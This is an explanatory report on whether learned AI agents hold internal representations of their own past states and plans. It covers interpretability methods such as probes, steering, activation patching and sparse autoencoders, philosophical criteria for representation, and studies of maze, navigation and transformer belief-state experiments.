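# Whether learned AI agents have internal representations of their own past states and plans

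## The systems in question and the tools for looking inside them

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and selects actions over time. This report covers learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the agent behaves well. Learned agents include networks that play puzzle games and the language models behind chatbots, for which each piece of text they produce counts as an action. These systems often act as if they remember what they have done and intend what they do next. Whether anything inside them represents that past or future is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one, because people disagree about what would count as a representation.

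A user might show a chatbot a sentence unrelated to food, ask for the first word that comes to mind, and get the reply "bread". When the user asks whether it meant to say that, the chatbot says yes and gives a reason. That answer may depend on activity in the network before "bread" appeared, or the network may have composed it afterwards from the visible conversation, as a stranger with the transcript could. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot settle which, because the training text includes demonstrations of introspection, from which a model can learn to sound introspective either way. The chatbot may not even have produced the word, since a user can type text into the model's own turn (a *prefill*) and the transcript will look the same.

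### What "past" and "plan" can mean

An agent's past could be what it observed, what it did, or what its internal states were at the time. For the chatbot, these are the user's sentence, the word "bread", and the numbers the network computed on the way to that word. Observations and actions together make up the agent's *history*. A transcript records nearly all of the history but none of the internal states, so a system can have perfect access to everything it saw and said without having any access to what was happening inside it at the time. Meaning to say a word, if a network can do such a thing, belongs with the internal states, which is why "did you mean that?" is a harder question than "what did you just say?" With the prefill, the transcript lists the planted word among the chatbot's actions even though the chatbot did not produce it.

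"Plan" is looser still. In the weakest usage an agent has a plan whenever an observer can predict its next actions from its internals. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a neat counterexample: a model that puts out 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict many of its future outputs from its internals, yet counting in twos takes no planning. A second usage has in mind a target outcome, such as a word on which a line of verse should end or a square on which a box should finish, with nothing about how to get there. Hanna and Ameisen complain that most earlier work on planning in language models looked for a goal of this kind and left out the reasoning towards it. The most demanding usage requires a structured course of action. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treat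 plans as sequences of possible future actions, and count an agent as planning only if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Evidence for a predictable next action is cheap by comparison, and it should not pass for evidence of a structured plan. (What makes any of these a *representation* is a further question.)

### Four kinds of system

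A network's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input. The *agent state* is whatever the agent carries from one step to the next and uses to choose actions. What this state consists of varies greatly between agents.

A purely reactive policy keeps no information from earlier steps. It chooses actions from the present observation alone, so the same observation always gives the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. A reactive agent can still look as though it remembers earlier moves in a puzzle where the whole board is in view, because the positions of the pieces already show most of what matters about those moves.

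A recurrent network combines each new observation with the state from the previous step: new state = *f*(old state, observation). The agent that Bush and colleagues examined is of this type. It plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Each of its three recurrent layers holds a "cell state" of 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board, or 2,048 numbers per layer, and the network updates these numbers three times before every move. The cell state stays the same size however long the game runs, so in a long enough game some information about the past must be lost.

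Transformers, the design behind most current language models, work differently. The model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and maintains a running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* likens to a memory or communication channel and puts at several thousand numbers wide. Every layer adds two updates to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

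*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + attention + MLP,

where *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position by itself. Attention moves information between positions. At every layer each position computes a query, a key and a value. The network compares the current position's query with the keys of the earlier positions and its own, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds in the values in those proportions. Later positions are out of bounds. Since a new token therefore cannot alter the keys and values of old ones, the software stores them and does not compute them again. That store is the *key-value cache*, and it grows with the conversation.

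The key-value cache holds the results of a model's earlier processing, and later tokens draw on them. In ordinary use it holds nothing that the text could not regenerate, because the same weights applied to the same text give the same keys and values, apart from rounding. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains to non-experts that each run of the model has only its weights and the prompt text to work with, which seems to leave no room for a memory of past internal states. A reader in the LessWrong thread on Lindsey's *emergent introspective awareness in large language models* asked how altering earlier activations could matter if the model goes through the whole conversation afresh each turn. It can matter if the cache keeps the effects of the alteration. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations while the cache fills,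 and stop before asking their question. The text is the same as in an untouched run, so any difference in the model's response must come through the cache.

The layout also keeps the last layer's output from reaching later positions directly, because each layer computes its keys and values from the stream as it enters that layer. The output becomes a set of probabilities over possible next tokens, the software picks one, and later positions receive only that token from the last layer. If the software randomly picks "bread" when its probability was 2%, it is not obvious that anything in the network chose it.

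The remaining kind of system wraps a language model in a program that lets it write notes or files and load them again later. These outlast the cache and can cover weeks of work, but they store only text. When the agent opens a file that reads "tried the second method, it failed, do the third next", the network computes fresh activations from those words, as it would if someone else had written them. The note may also be wrong or incomplete.

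When an episode ends, the program running a recurrent game-playing agent normally resets the agent's state, which erases its record of that game. After a conversation with a language model ends, the cache is eventually deleted. Reopening the saved conversation rebuilds the cache from the text, while a new conversation starts without the old cache or text, though an agent that writes notes keeps its files. The weights persist in all these cases. They carry the effects of training, but a conversation doesn't change them unless a developer later trains on it.

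### Linear probes

Barez and colleagues arrange the methods for studying a network along a spectrum from correlational to causal. Probes fall towards the correlational end. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

Bush and colleagues looked for properties such as "the agent will push a box left off this square" in their trained agent's activations. They let the agent play 3,000 levels, saved its activations, and labelled each square at each step with what the agent went on to do there, which is known only after the episode ends. They then fitted probes to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the agent.

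The arithmetic is short. Say there are only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has learned the weights (1.5, 0.5, −2). Multiply in pairs and add:

score = 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

A standard squashing function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of about 0.82, so the probe predicts a push to the left. At another moment the activations are (−1, 2, 1), which give a score of −2.5 and a probability of about 0.08. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the current activations lie along it. When there are several possible answers, each has its own set of weights, and the probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The smaller Sokoban probes had five possible answers (up, down, left, right, never) and used 32 activations per square, so each probe had 160 weights.

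A high score on fresh data shows that the information is there in a form a simple formula can extract. But the probe could be working out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training a second probe on the raw picture of the board and comparing the two. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes another check, in which the researcher also trains the probe on randomised labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts that score from the score on the true labels. We learn very little about the network if the probe scores 90% on the true labels and 85% on the random ones.

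Neither safeguard addresses what Belinkov calls a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found. A probe could predict an agent's next five moves from its activations even if the network does not use that information to choose them. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that no linear probe can recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

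A closely related method, the *logit lens*, needs no training. It takes the step that normally turns the last layer's state into next-token probabilities and applies it to earlier layers, to show which words the state at each layer is closest to. Lincroft and colleagues stress that this is an approximation, because later layers may replace the leading word and important information may never appear as a word.

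### Steering

A researcher can test whether an activation matters with an *intervention*, which means changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour. *Steering* is an intervention that adds a vector: new activations = old activations + strength × vector. Lindsey made one such vector by recording a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. This cancels most of what the two prompts have in common and should leave roughly "capitals". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues start from many pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt asks the model to talk about a concept and the other asks it to talk about anything. They extract the main direction along which the activations differ and add it in the middle third of the model's 64 layers.

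In the three-number example, adding the probe's weights to the activations that scored −2.5 changes those activations to (0.5, 2.5, −1) and raises the score to 4. This increase follows from arithmetic alone, so it isn't evidence about the agent. We learn about the agent by checking whether it now pushes the box left.

If adding a direction to a network's activations changes the agent's behaviour, the direction can influence that behaviour. It is less certain that the agent relies on the direction without intervention, because a hard enough push can put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control. If they have the same effect, the effect came from the disturbance rather than the direction's content. A successful test also doesn't show that the network keeps the concept only in that direction. Barez and colleagues note that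 a direction which steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

### Activation patching

*Patching* replaces activations with ones from another run of the same network, so the substitutes are at least values the network really computes. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt to see its normal answer. On a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved activation from the same layer and position. If the answer becomes "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the outcome. The researcher then repeats this across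 layers and positions.

Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If two components each store an agent's next move and the agent needs only one of them, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it plays no part. If the agent needs both, restoring only one changes nothing, and the sufficiency test can lead to the same mistake. Some networks also have backup components that take over when the usual one fails.

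Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. The landmark prompts can help locate where the model processes the landmark, but not where it represents that the sentence is in English, because both sentences are in English. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the findings apply only to the kinds of prompt tested and do not support claims about the model's behaviour on other kinds.

### Sparse features

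Probing and steering both start with a concept the researcher already has in mind, whereas sparse features are an attempt to find the concepts the network itself uses. Interpreting single neurons mostly fails because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

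A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that approximates an activation vector *h* as a sum of entries, called *features*, from a large learned dictionary. In the formula *h* ≈ *Dz*, *D* is the dictionary and *z* lists how much of each feature to use. The network is trained to rebuild *h* accurately while keeping almost all of *z* at zero. A vector of 4,000 numbers might get a dictionary of 32,000 features, with a few dozen active at once. Hanna and Ameisen use a variant, the *transcoder*, which takes the input of one of the model's MLPs and predicts that MLP's output through the same kind of sparse list.

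Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. They check the label by intervening, for instance by setting the feature to zero or multiplying it by five, and seeing whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. Without that check, a label is a guess from examples, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may have no causal role or may be artefacts of the method. The dictionary also reconstructs the network's activations imperfectly, so it can miss something the network uses.

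Even a well-tested label may not show whether a feature reflects earlier text or prepares for what the model will write next. A feature for "bread" may be active because the word appeared earlier, because the topic is baking, or because the model is about to write it. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to vary what came before and what comes next separately.

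## What makes an internal state a memory or a plan

The ambiguity of the "bread" feature also arises in a system small enough to describe completely. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a light comes on at its left or its right, equally often. After the light goes off, the agent walks down the middle of a corridor that looks the same on every trial, and at the junction it earns a reward for turning to the side where the light was. A purely reactive agent can't beat chance, because nothing it sees at the junction depends on the light. An agent that stores one bit can get every trial right. It sets the bit to 1 if the light was on the left and 0 if it was on the right, then turns left at the junction if the bit is 1 and right if it is 0.

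We could read a 1 as a memory ("the light was on the left"), as an intention ("I will turn left"), or simply as the state of a switch that connects lights to turns. Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation, and the bit is one in that sense. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the conditions these philosophers widely accept into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding calls these conditions building blocks because philosophers disagree about the details, but suggests that experimenters could treat them as roughly necessary and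 sufficient.

### Carrying information

Activations carry information about a property if knowing them reduces uncertainty about it. The usual measure is mutual information:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once the activations *h* are known. In the maze there is one bit of uncertainty about the light. If the agent's stored bit is always right, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1. If noise flips the stored bit on one trial in ten, about 0.47 of a bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information falls to 0.53. A probe's expected loss can't fall below the remaining uncertainty, so a probe that does well on fresh data guarantees that at least some information is there. Harding therefore uses a successful probe as the test for this condition.

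The information is in the pattern across trials, not in any single value. A 1 corresponds to "left" only because of how the agent generally sets the bit, and an agent with the opposite code would perform equally well.

This condition is too weak, because almost anything meets it. The maze bit carries information about the light, but also about the agent's light sensor, the coming turn and the switch the experimenter pressed. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, objects to calling a state a representation merely because some stimulus reliably triggers it. According to Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, the cases Ramsey has in mind include fly-detecting cells in frogs and the Venus flytrap's mechanism for detecting prey.

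Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is more optimistic that correlations can ground content, but he sets two requirements. As Harding explains the view, the correlation must hold across a range of cases for a single underlying reason, which excludes coincidences, and it must help explain how the system succeeds at its task. The second requirement is the more important one, and it concerns how the system uses information as well as whether it carries it.

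### Being used

Belinkov warns that a probe may find information the network does not use. In the maze, this would happen if the agent stored a second bit for the colour of the light and nothing later in the network used it. The agent would behave identically without that bit. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier findings of such unused information in real models.

The model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 fails for a subtler reason, because it may well use the state that the probe reads. Suppose the model has just output 4 and computes the next number by adding two. A probe can predict 6, 8, 10 and 12 perfectly from the internal state for "4", but the model uses that state only to get 6. The number 12 plays no part in choosing 6, and the probe does the extrapolating. A state counts as a plan only if the information about the future affects what the network does now, which isn't guaranteed when the network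 uses a state from which an observer can predict the future.

Hanna and Ameisen turn this into two causal conditions for language models. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two positions later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write a context into which the word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing later. That would satisfy only the forward condition, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is, so the representation probably doesn't cause it. A model would satisfy both conditions if its representation of "accountant" caused it to write "an" rather than "a" and then "accountant". By the same standard, the maze agent's bit would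 need to affect the steps before the junction, perhaps by making the agent drift towards the left wall.

Harding tests whether a system uses information about a property by intervening on its activations. The change must make all plausible probes for that property less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same answers as before. If the system was using the information, its performance should get worse in a way that fits the loss of that information. For example, suppose a model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% could also hurt performance, but it would not be evidence that the model was using that information. In the maze, wiping the bit should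 make the agent turn left half the time, whatever the light did. If the agent stops walking, the intervention has broken something else.

Neuroscientists have a similar requirement. Pohl and colleagues (2026) call a neural response "functional" when it makes information about a feature available to other cognitive processes, such as those that produce motor commands.

The same activations usually carry information about several properties, so removing one may disturb the others. Harding suggests comparing the effect of the removal with that of random changes of the same size, and running the test on inputs where the properties don't occur together. Neither helps with the maze as it stands, because the light and the turn always match and there is only one bit. An experimenter cannot remove "the light was on the left" and leave "I will turn left" in place. Harding accepts that when two properties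 are this closely tied, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

### The job description challenge

Ramsey has a deeper objection to relying on use. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he kept asking how the internal nodes of neural networks functioned as representations, and was often told "what else could they be doing?" He came to think they could simply be relays. A stimulus sets a node, the node affects other nodes, and we can fully explain this causal process without mentioning what the node stands for. His *job description challenge* is to explain what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation.

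Ramsey thinks some states meet the challenge. When a system solves a problem by running an internal model of it, parts of the model stand in for parts of the problem. He finds such models in classical computational theories of the mind, which work with explicit symbols, and denies that most neural-network theories have them. On this view the maze bit looks like a relay, because the light sets it and it sets the turn. An agent that tried out both turns in an internal model of the maze before choosing one would be a much better candidate for having representations, even if it were a neural network.

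Shea replies by appealing to how the system came to work as it does. He ties representation to *task functions*, outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process, such as learning from feedback, has stabilised. He argues that such processes favour robust outcomes, and that relying on internal states with exploitable relations to the world is a good way to achieve them. In the maze, training rewarded turns towards the light's side, and the bit helped to earn those rewards because it matched the light. The match therefore helps to explain why the trained agent has this bit and why it succeeds. A wire that someone connected at random might cause the same turn, but its match with the light would not explain how it got there. Shea's account thus gives a definite meaning to the idea that a system uses a state *because* it carries information.

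It doesn't fully answer Ramsey, who could say that training has merely produced a well-designed relay. Akagi instead allows reliably triggered states to be representations, but only in systems that people construe as organisms. That may describe how scientists talk, but for a trained network the dispute then becomes whether anyone should construe the network as an organism.

Plans raise a version of the challenge that Ramsey hardly discusses. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes *descriptive* states, which carry information about how things are, from *directive* states, which shape what a system does. Directive states include intentions, but also *triggers*, which reliably bring about a behaviour without representing anything. Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about a specific outcome through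 different behaviours. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, and Ward sees no need to say that the neuron represents the command "contract". By contrast, a state in the premotor cortex that leads to grasping can bring about a grasp with different fingers, from different starting positions and on objects of different shapes.

The maze bit fails this test if it only ever makes the agent turn left. An experimenter could check by blocking the usual way into the left arm, or by starting the agent from the far side of the junction, where reaching the left arm takes a right turn. If the same internal state still leads the agent to the left arm, it represents something closer to "get to the left arm" than to "turn left".

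This seems to conflict with an established view among philosophers who model representations as signals between a sender and a receiver. They often treat a signal as a command if the receiver always responds with the same act, and as information if the response varies. On this view, the maze bit would be a particularly pure command. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has. Without that assumption, their test would also imply that the heart commands the blood to deliver nutrients.

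Ward's own test does not settle when two behaviours count as different, which is a weakness. If a left turn in three steps is a different behaviour from a left turn in four, nearly every trigger becomes a representation. Ward suggests letting the purpose of the explanation determine how finely to distinguish behaviours, or treating two behaviours as different only when the part of the system that uses the state does so. Ward admits that both suggestions leave some vagueness. The test is still useful in practice because an experimenter can change the route to an outcome.

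### Being wrong

A state that represents the light should be able to misrepresent it, which is different from having no information about it. If the bit were random on every trial, it would not represent the light. If the bit normally matches the light but noise flips it on one trial, the agent has a false memory on that trial.

Harding's test is to correct the suspected mistake and see whether performance improves. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the relevant activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving the rest alone as far as possible, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. In the simpler maze example, the light was on the left, but noise has flipped the bit to 0. If the experimenter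 sets it back to 1, the agent should turn left and collect the reward.

Descriptive representations, such as memories, are true or false, while directive ones, such as intentions, are satisfied or unsatisfied. Suppose the bit is an intention and noise flips it in the corridor. The agent now intends to turn right, and does. It gets no reward, but it has carried out its intention. Suppose instead that the bit stays at 1, but the agent slips at the junction and ends up on the right. The bit was correct throughout if it is a memory, but went unsatisfied if it is an intention. Harding wrote the tests for properties of a network's input, so they suit memories better than plans. To test for a plan, the experimenter also has to compare the state with what the agent later does, and find out why the two differ when they do.

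It is less clear what makes any of this an error *for the system*, and not just for an observer. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises this problem for language models. Measures of information describe correlations, which can be weak but not mistaken. If a language model's function is to predict the next token, a model that predicts well is correct by its own standard, even when what it writes is false.

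For Shea, the standard for error comes from what the agent has learned. Feedback in the maze stabilised turns towards the light's side, so a state that sends the agent to the other side is in error. Harding specifies the task and judges errors relative to it. That works well for the maze but less cleanly for language models, because developers first train them to predict text and then train them further on other objectives. A state that leads a model to continue a liar's speech with another lie helps it predict text, but may count as an error if the task is to answer questions truthfully. Anyone who claims that a language model misremembers something should therefore say which task they are judging it by.

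### A signal that reverses the rule

A small change to the maze means that the light alone no longer determines the correct turn. On half of the trials, a tone sounds halfway down the corridor to signal that the reward is on the side *opposite* the light. The experimenter examines the agent's state between the halfway point and the turn.

| Light | Tone | Correct turn | State if it holds the light's side | State if it holds the coming turn |
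|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | no | left | left | left |
| left | yes | right | left | right |
| right | no | right | right | right |
| right | yes | left | right | left |

The last two columns agree on silent trials, so the original maze could not separate them, but they are opposites on trials with a tone. An experimenter can train a probe to tell left from right on silent trials and then apply it to trials with a tone. If the probe's outputs match the light, the state it reads is retrospective; if they match the turn, the state has become prospective.

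Neuroscientists draw this distinction for brain activity during a delay. *Retrospective coding* is activity that reflects what an animal has seen or done, and *prospective coding* reflects what it is about to do or expects to see. A standard way to separate them is to have a monkey look away from where a spot flashed, so that the flash and the eye movement are on opposite sides. Researchers recording from the prefrontal cortex in such tasks have found neurons of both kinds.

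An agent that waits until the junction to work out its turn must remember both the light's side and the tone. An agent that works out the turn as soon as the tone sounds can forget the light and store only the turn, which takes one bit. A third agent might store the turn and still remember the light, so that it holds both a plan and a memory. Interventions can show whether the two are separate. They are if changing one internal state alters the turn but not the agent's answer to a later question about the light, and changing another alters the answer but not the turn.

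The agent's activations before the tone are harder to interpret. When tones occur on half of the trials, these early activations carry one bit of information about the light and none about the eventual turn. When tones occur on one trial in five, they still carry one bit about the light, and about 0.28 bits about the turn. Neither result proves that the early activations are a memory, because the agent may have intended to turn left until it heard the tone. A better test would use other trials on which the agent learns that it should turn left without seeing a light. If the activations that precede those turns also appear early in the corridor after a light on the left, the agent is probably already preparing the turn. If they don't, and there is no other sign of preparation, it is safer to call the early activations a memory.

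### Whose past and whose plan

Nothing so far justifies the "I" in the reading "I will turn left". Only one agent runs in the maze, so a state that represents a left turn can play the same role as one that represents *my* left turn. The person describing the agent adds the "I". A state of this kind is *first-order*, meaning that it represents an event, an action or an outcome, but not whose it is.

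If two agents take turns in the maze, watch each other, and are each rewarded for choosing the side they did not choose on their own last run, a state for "someone went left" no longer suffices. Each agent needs a state that distinguishes its own left turns from the other agent's and affects its next choice. That state can be wrong, as when the agent treats the other's turn as its own. Having such a state is a modest form of *self-attribution*, which need not involve a concept of a self. A chatbot faces a similar problem when its response contains a prefilled word. Representing that "bread" appears in its response is first-order, while representing that it produced "bread" is self-attributing.

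Self-attribution assumes there is a single agent doing the attributing. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that if we explain an AI system's agency by its internal representations, we should require some unity of purpose. An agent trained on one reward in one maze plausibly has this unity. It is harder to tell whether a language model does, because it can write in many different voices.

An agent can also represent its own representations. Suppose the light was on the left, but noise has flipped the stored bit from 1 (left) to 0 (right). A state that represents the memory should match the stored bit, because "my memory is that the light was on the right" is true even though the light was on the left. An agent that rechecks the light whenever its stored value is close to 0.5 may not have such a state, since it may be responding directly to the weak value without representing it as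 weak. To show that the agent has one, an experimenter would have to find a state that carries information about the memory, that the agent uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong about the memory.

Most claims about what learned agents store and plan need only first-order representations. A game-playing agent can represent where a box should go, and a language model can represent a rhyme it is heading for, without representing either as its own. A model that distinguishes its own words from prefilled ones needs self-attribution if it does so by representing who produced them, but not if it merely notices that a word is odd. The chatbot that says it meant to write "bread" is making a stronger claim than either of these, about an earlier internal state of its own that may no longer exist when someone asks. For example, once the tone has sounded, an agent that stores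 only its coming turn has overwritten any earlier intention to turn left. If it can infer that intention from the new turn and the rule, it will give the right answer without remembering.

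## What agents keep of their past

In the T-maze, the light always indicated the reward's side, so the agent only had to store one bit. Suppose instead that the light flashes several times as the agent moves down the corridor, and each flash has an 80% chance of being on the reward's side. The flashes have ended by the time the agent reaches the junction, and it still can't see the reward. A purely reactive agent fails here too, and *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) notes that such agents are generally suboptimal when one observation doesn't reveal the whole situation. To do better, an agent has to update its state at every step, as a recurrent network does, using its last action and the new observation.

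Two histories that produce the same agent state also produce the same action probabilities. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) use this fact to prove a minimum on what a successful agent must remember. Suppose the maze agent turns left on 90% of trials when the reward is on the left and on 10% when it is on the right. If its state at the junction had the same distribution in both cases, it would turn left equally often. Because the rates differ by 0.8, the two distributions must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem extends this to any two environments in which a near-optimal agent reaches the same-looking place but needs different actions there. Situations that call for the same action can still share a state, and the proof doesn't require the agent to keep a record of the events from which it learned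 which situation it was in.

### Belief states

An agent that knows how its environment works can choose optimally from its *belief state*, the probability of each hidden situation given the history so far. The update is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*′) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

The sum accounts for how the hidden situation may have changed since the last step. The first factor gives more weight to situations that make the new observation likely, and rescaling makes the results add up to one.

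In the maze the reward never moves, so the sum drops out. A left flash (L) is four times as likely when the reward is on the left (80%) as when it is on the right (20%). Each L therefore multiplies the odds that the reward is on the left by four, and each right flash (R) divides them by four.

| History | Odds of left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 0.8 |
| LLR | 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 | 0.8 |
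| LRL | 4 ÷ 4 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 |
| RLL | 1 ÷ 4 × 4 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 |

An optimal agent can treat these four histories as one because it needs only a running tally of left flashes minus right flashes. After 20 flashes, there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible tallies. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple additive memory like this can reproduce the belief exactly, on a logarithmic scale, whenever the hidden situation changes deterministically or doesn't change at all.

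The tally carries some information about the past, since a positive tally means more left flashes than right. But the agent uses it to estimate where the reward is now. An agent that read on a sign that "left" had a probability of 0.8 could be in exactly the same state without having seen any flashes. So an agent can use its past very well without representing it *as* past, and a tally of +1 doesn't record which side flashed first.

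An agent can even keep the tally outside itself. If it stepped left at every left flash and right at every right flash, its position in the corridor would record the count. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) includes such traces, which an agent leaves in its surroundings and later acts on, among the memory mechanisms of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Merging L and LLR is safe here only because the agent knows that the lights are 80% reliable. Suppose instead that the lights are always right in half of all mazes and right 60% of the time in the other half. After a single L, the probability of "left" is still 0.8. But a light that is always right can't produce LLR, so after LLR the agent must be in a 60% maze, and the probability of "left" falls to 0.6. The two histories now need different states. How much of its past an agent can safely discard depends on what it already knows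 and on what it will have to do later.

### The blind navigators

Optimal agents *may* merge histories, but whether trained agents do is an empirical question. In the classic study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to reach a given point in virtual replicas of real houses. At each step the agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, with no camera, touch or collision signal. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it had a limit of 2,000 steps. Nothing in the design or the reward favoured building a map.

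The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. They scored 62.9% on path efficiency, which compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A hand-written program that heads for the goal and follows walls around obstacles scored 46%, even when an oracle supplied the correct turn at each wall.

The agent needed its memory to navigate. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its state from only its last *k* observations and measured how well it navigated. With *k* = 1 it almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps, in which it covers 89 metres on average. Because the agent had never trained with a shortened memory, they also trained agents with fixed memory limits. Agents with the largest limit they could train, 256 steps, still performed worse than those with unlimited memory.

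A linear probe on the agent's internal state predicted with 98% accuracy whether its last action had ended in a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor. A probe using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers reached 96%.

To test for longer-lasting contents, the researchers copied one agent's final state, after it had reached its goal, into a second agent at the starting point and gave it the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0% on efficiency, against 62.9% for the first. Only part of that gain came from the transplanted memory, which added 13 points compared with starting the second agent with an empty state or with the state of an untrained network led along the same route. The memory helped as much on the return trip, which suggests it was more than a list of moves. However, the researchers had trained the second agent to exploit such memories, so the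 transplant shows that the first agent's memory held usable information about the layout, but not how the first agent used it.

They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the final state. Its overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network's state. The difference is clear, but the map is rough, and some of the overlap comes from general patterns in houses that the decoder learned, such as a wall usually having another wall opposite.

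A decoder used to recover where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier was less accurate on detours, stretches where the agent had looped back on itself. The agent's state held more about the useful part of the route than about the rest. This may not hold for agents with richer senses. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps when they tried to decode them from agents with a depth camera.

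Other recurrent agents show the same selectivity. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) measured the mutual information between agents' states and the correct beliefs during training. It rose for the hidden variables that mattered for choosing actions and fell for those that didn't. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues trained recurrent agents to forage in a 96 × 96 world while seeing only a 9 × 11 window of it. After exploring, the agents returned to food patches by direct routes and favoured patches where they had eaten less before. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made performance much worse. Some of the agents were also trained to report their own position. Agents without this training did worse in large arenas because they lost track of where they were. Decoding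 position from the agents that had it is therefore weaker evidence of what reward alone produces.

### Belief states in transformers

A language model can also predict the next word better by inferring facts that may never appear in the text, such as which character in a story is lying. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers form belief states by training small ones on sequences from *hidden Markov models*. These processes move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each move.

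One of their illustrations is a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. An observer who comes in partway and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random one. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances, yet they are in different belief states, because only the first knows that a 0 will follow the next digit. A network that kept only its prediction of the next digit would lose this difference and predict the digit after it less accurately.

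For a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and a linear map from the trained network's activations reproduced it. The pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input. In a second process, where many belief states share the same next-symbol prediction, distances between the network's activations matched distances between the correct beliefs well (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). The beliefs became readable only when the researchers combined all the network's layers.

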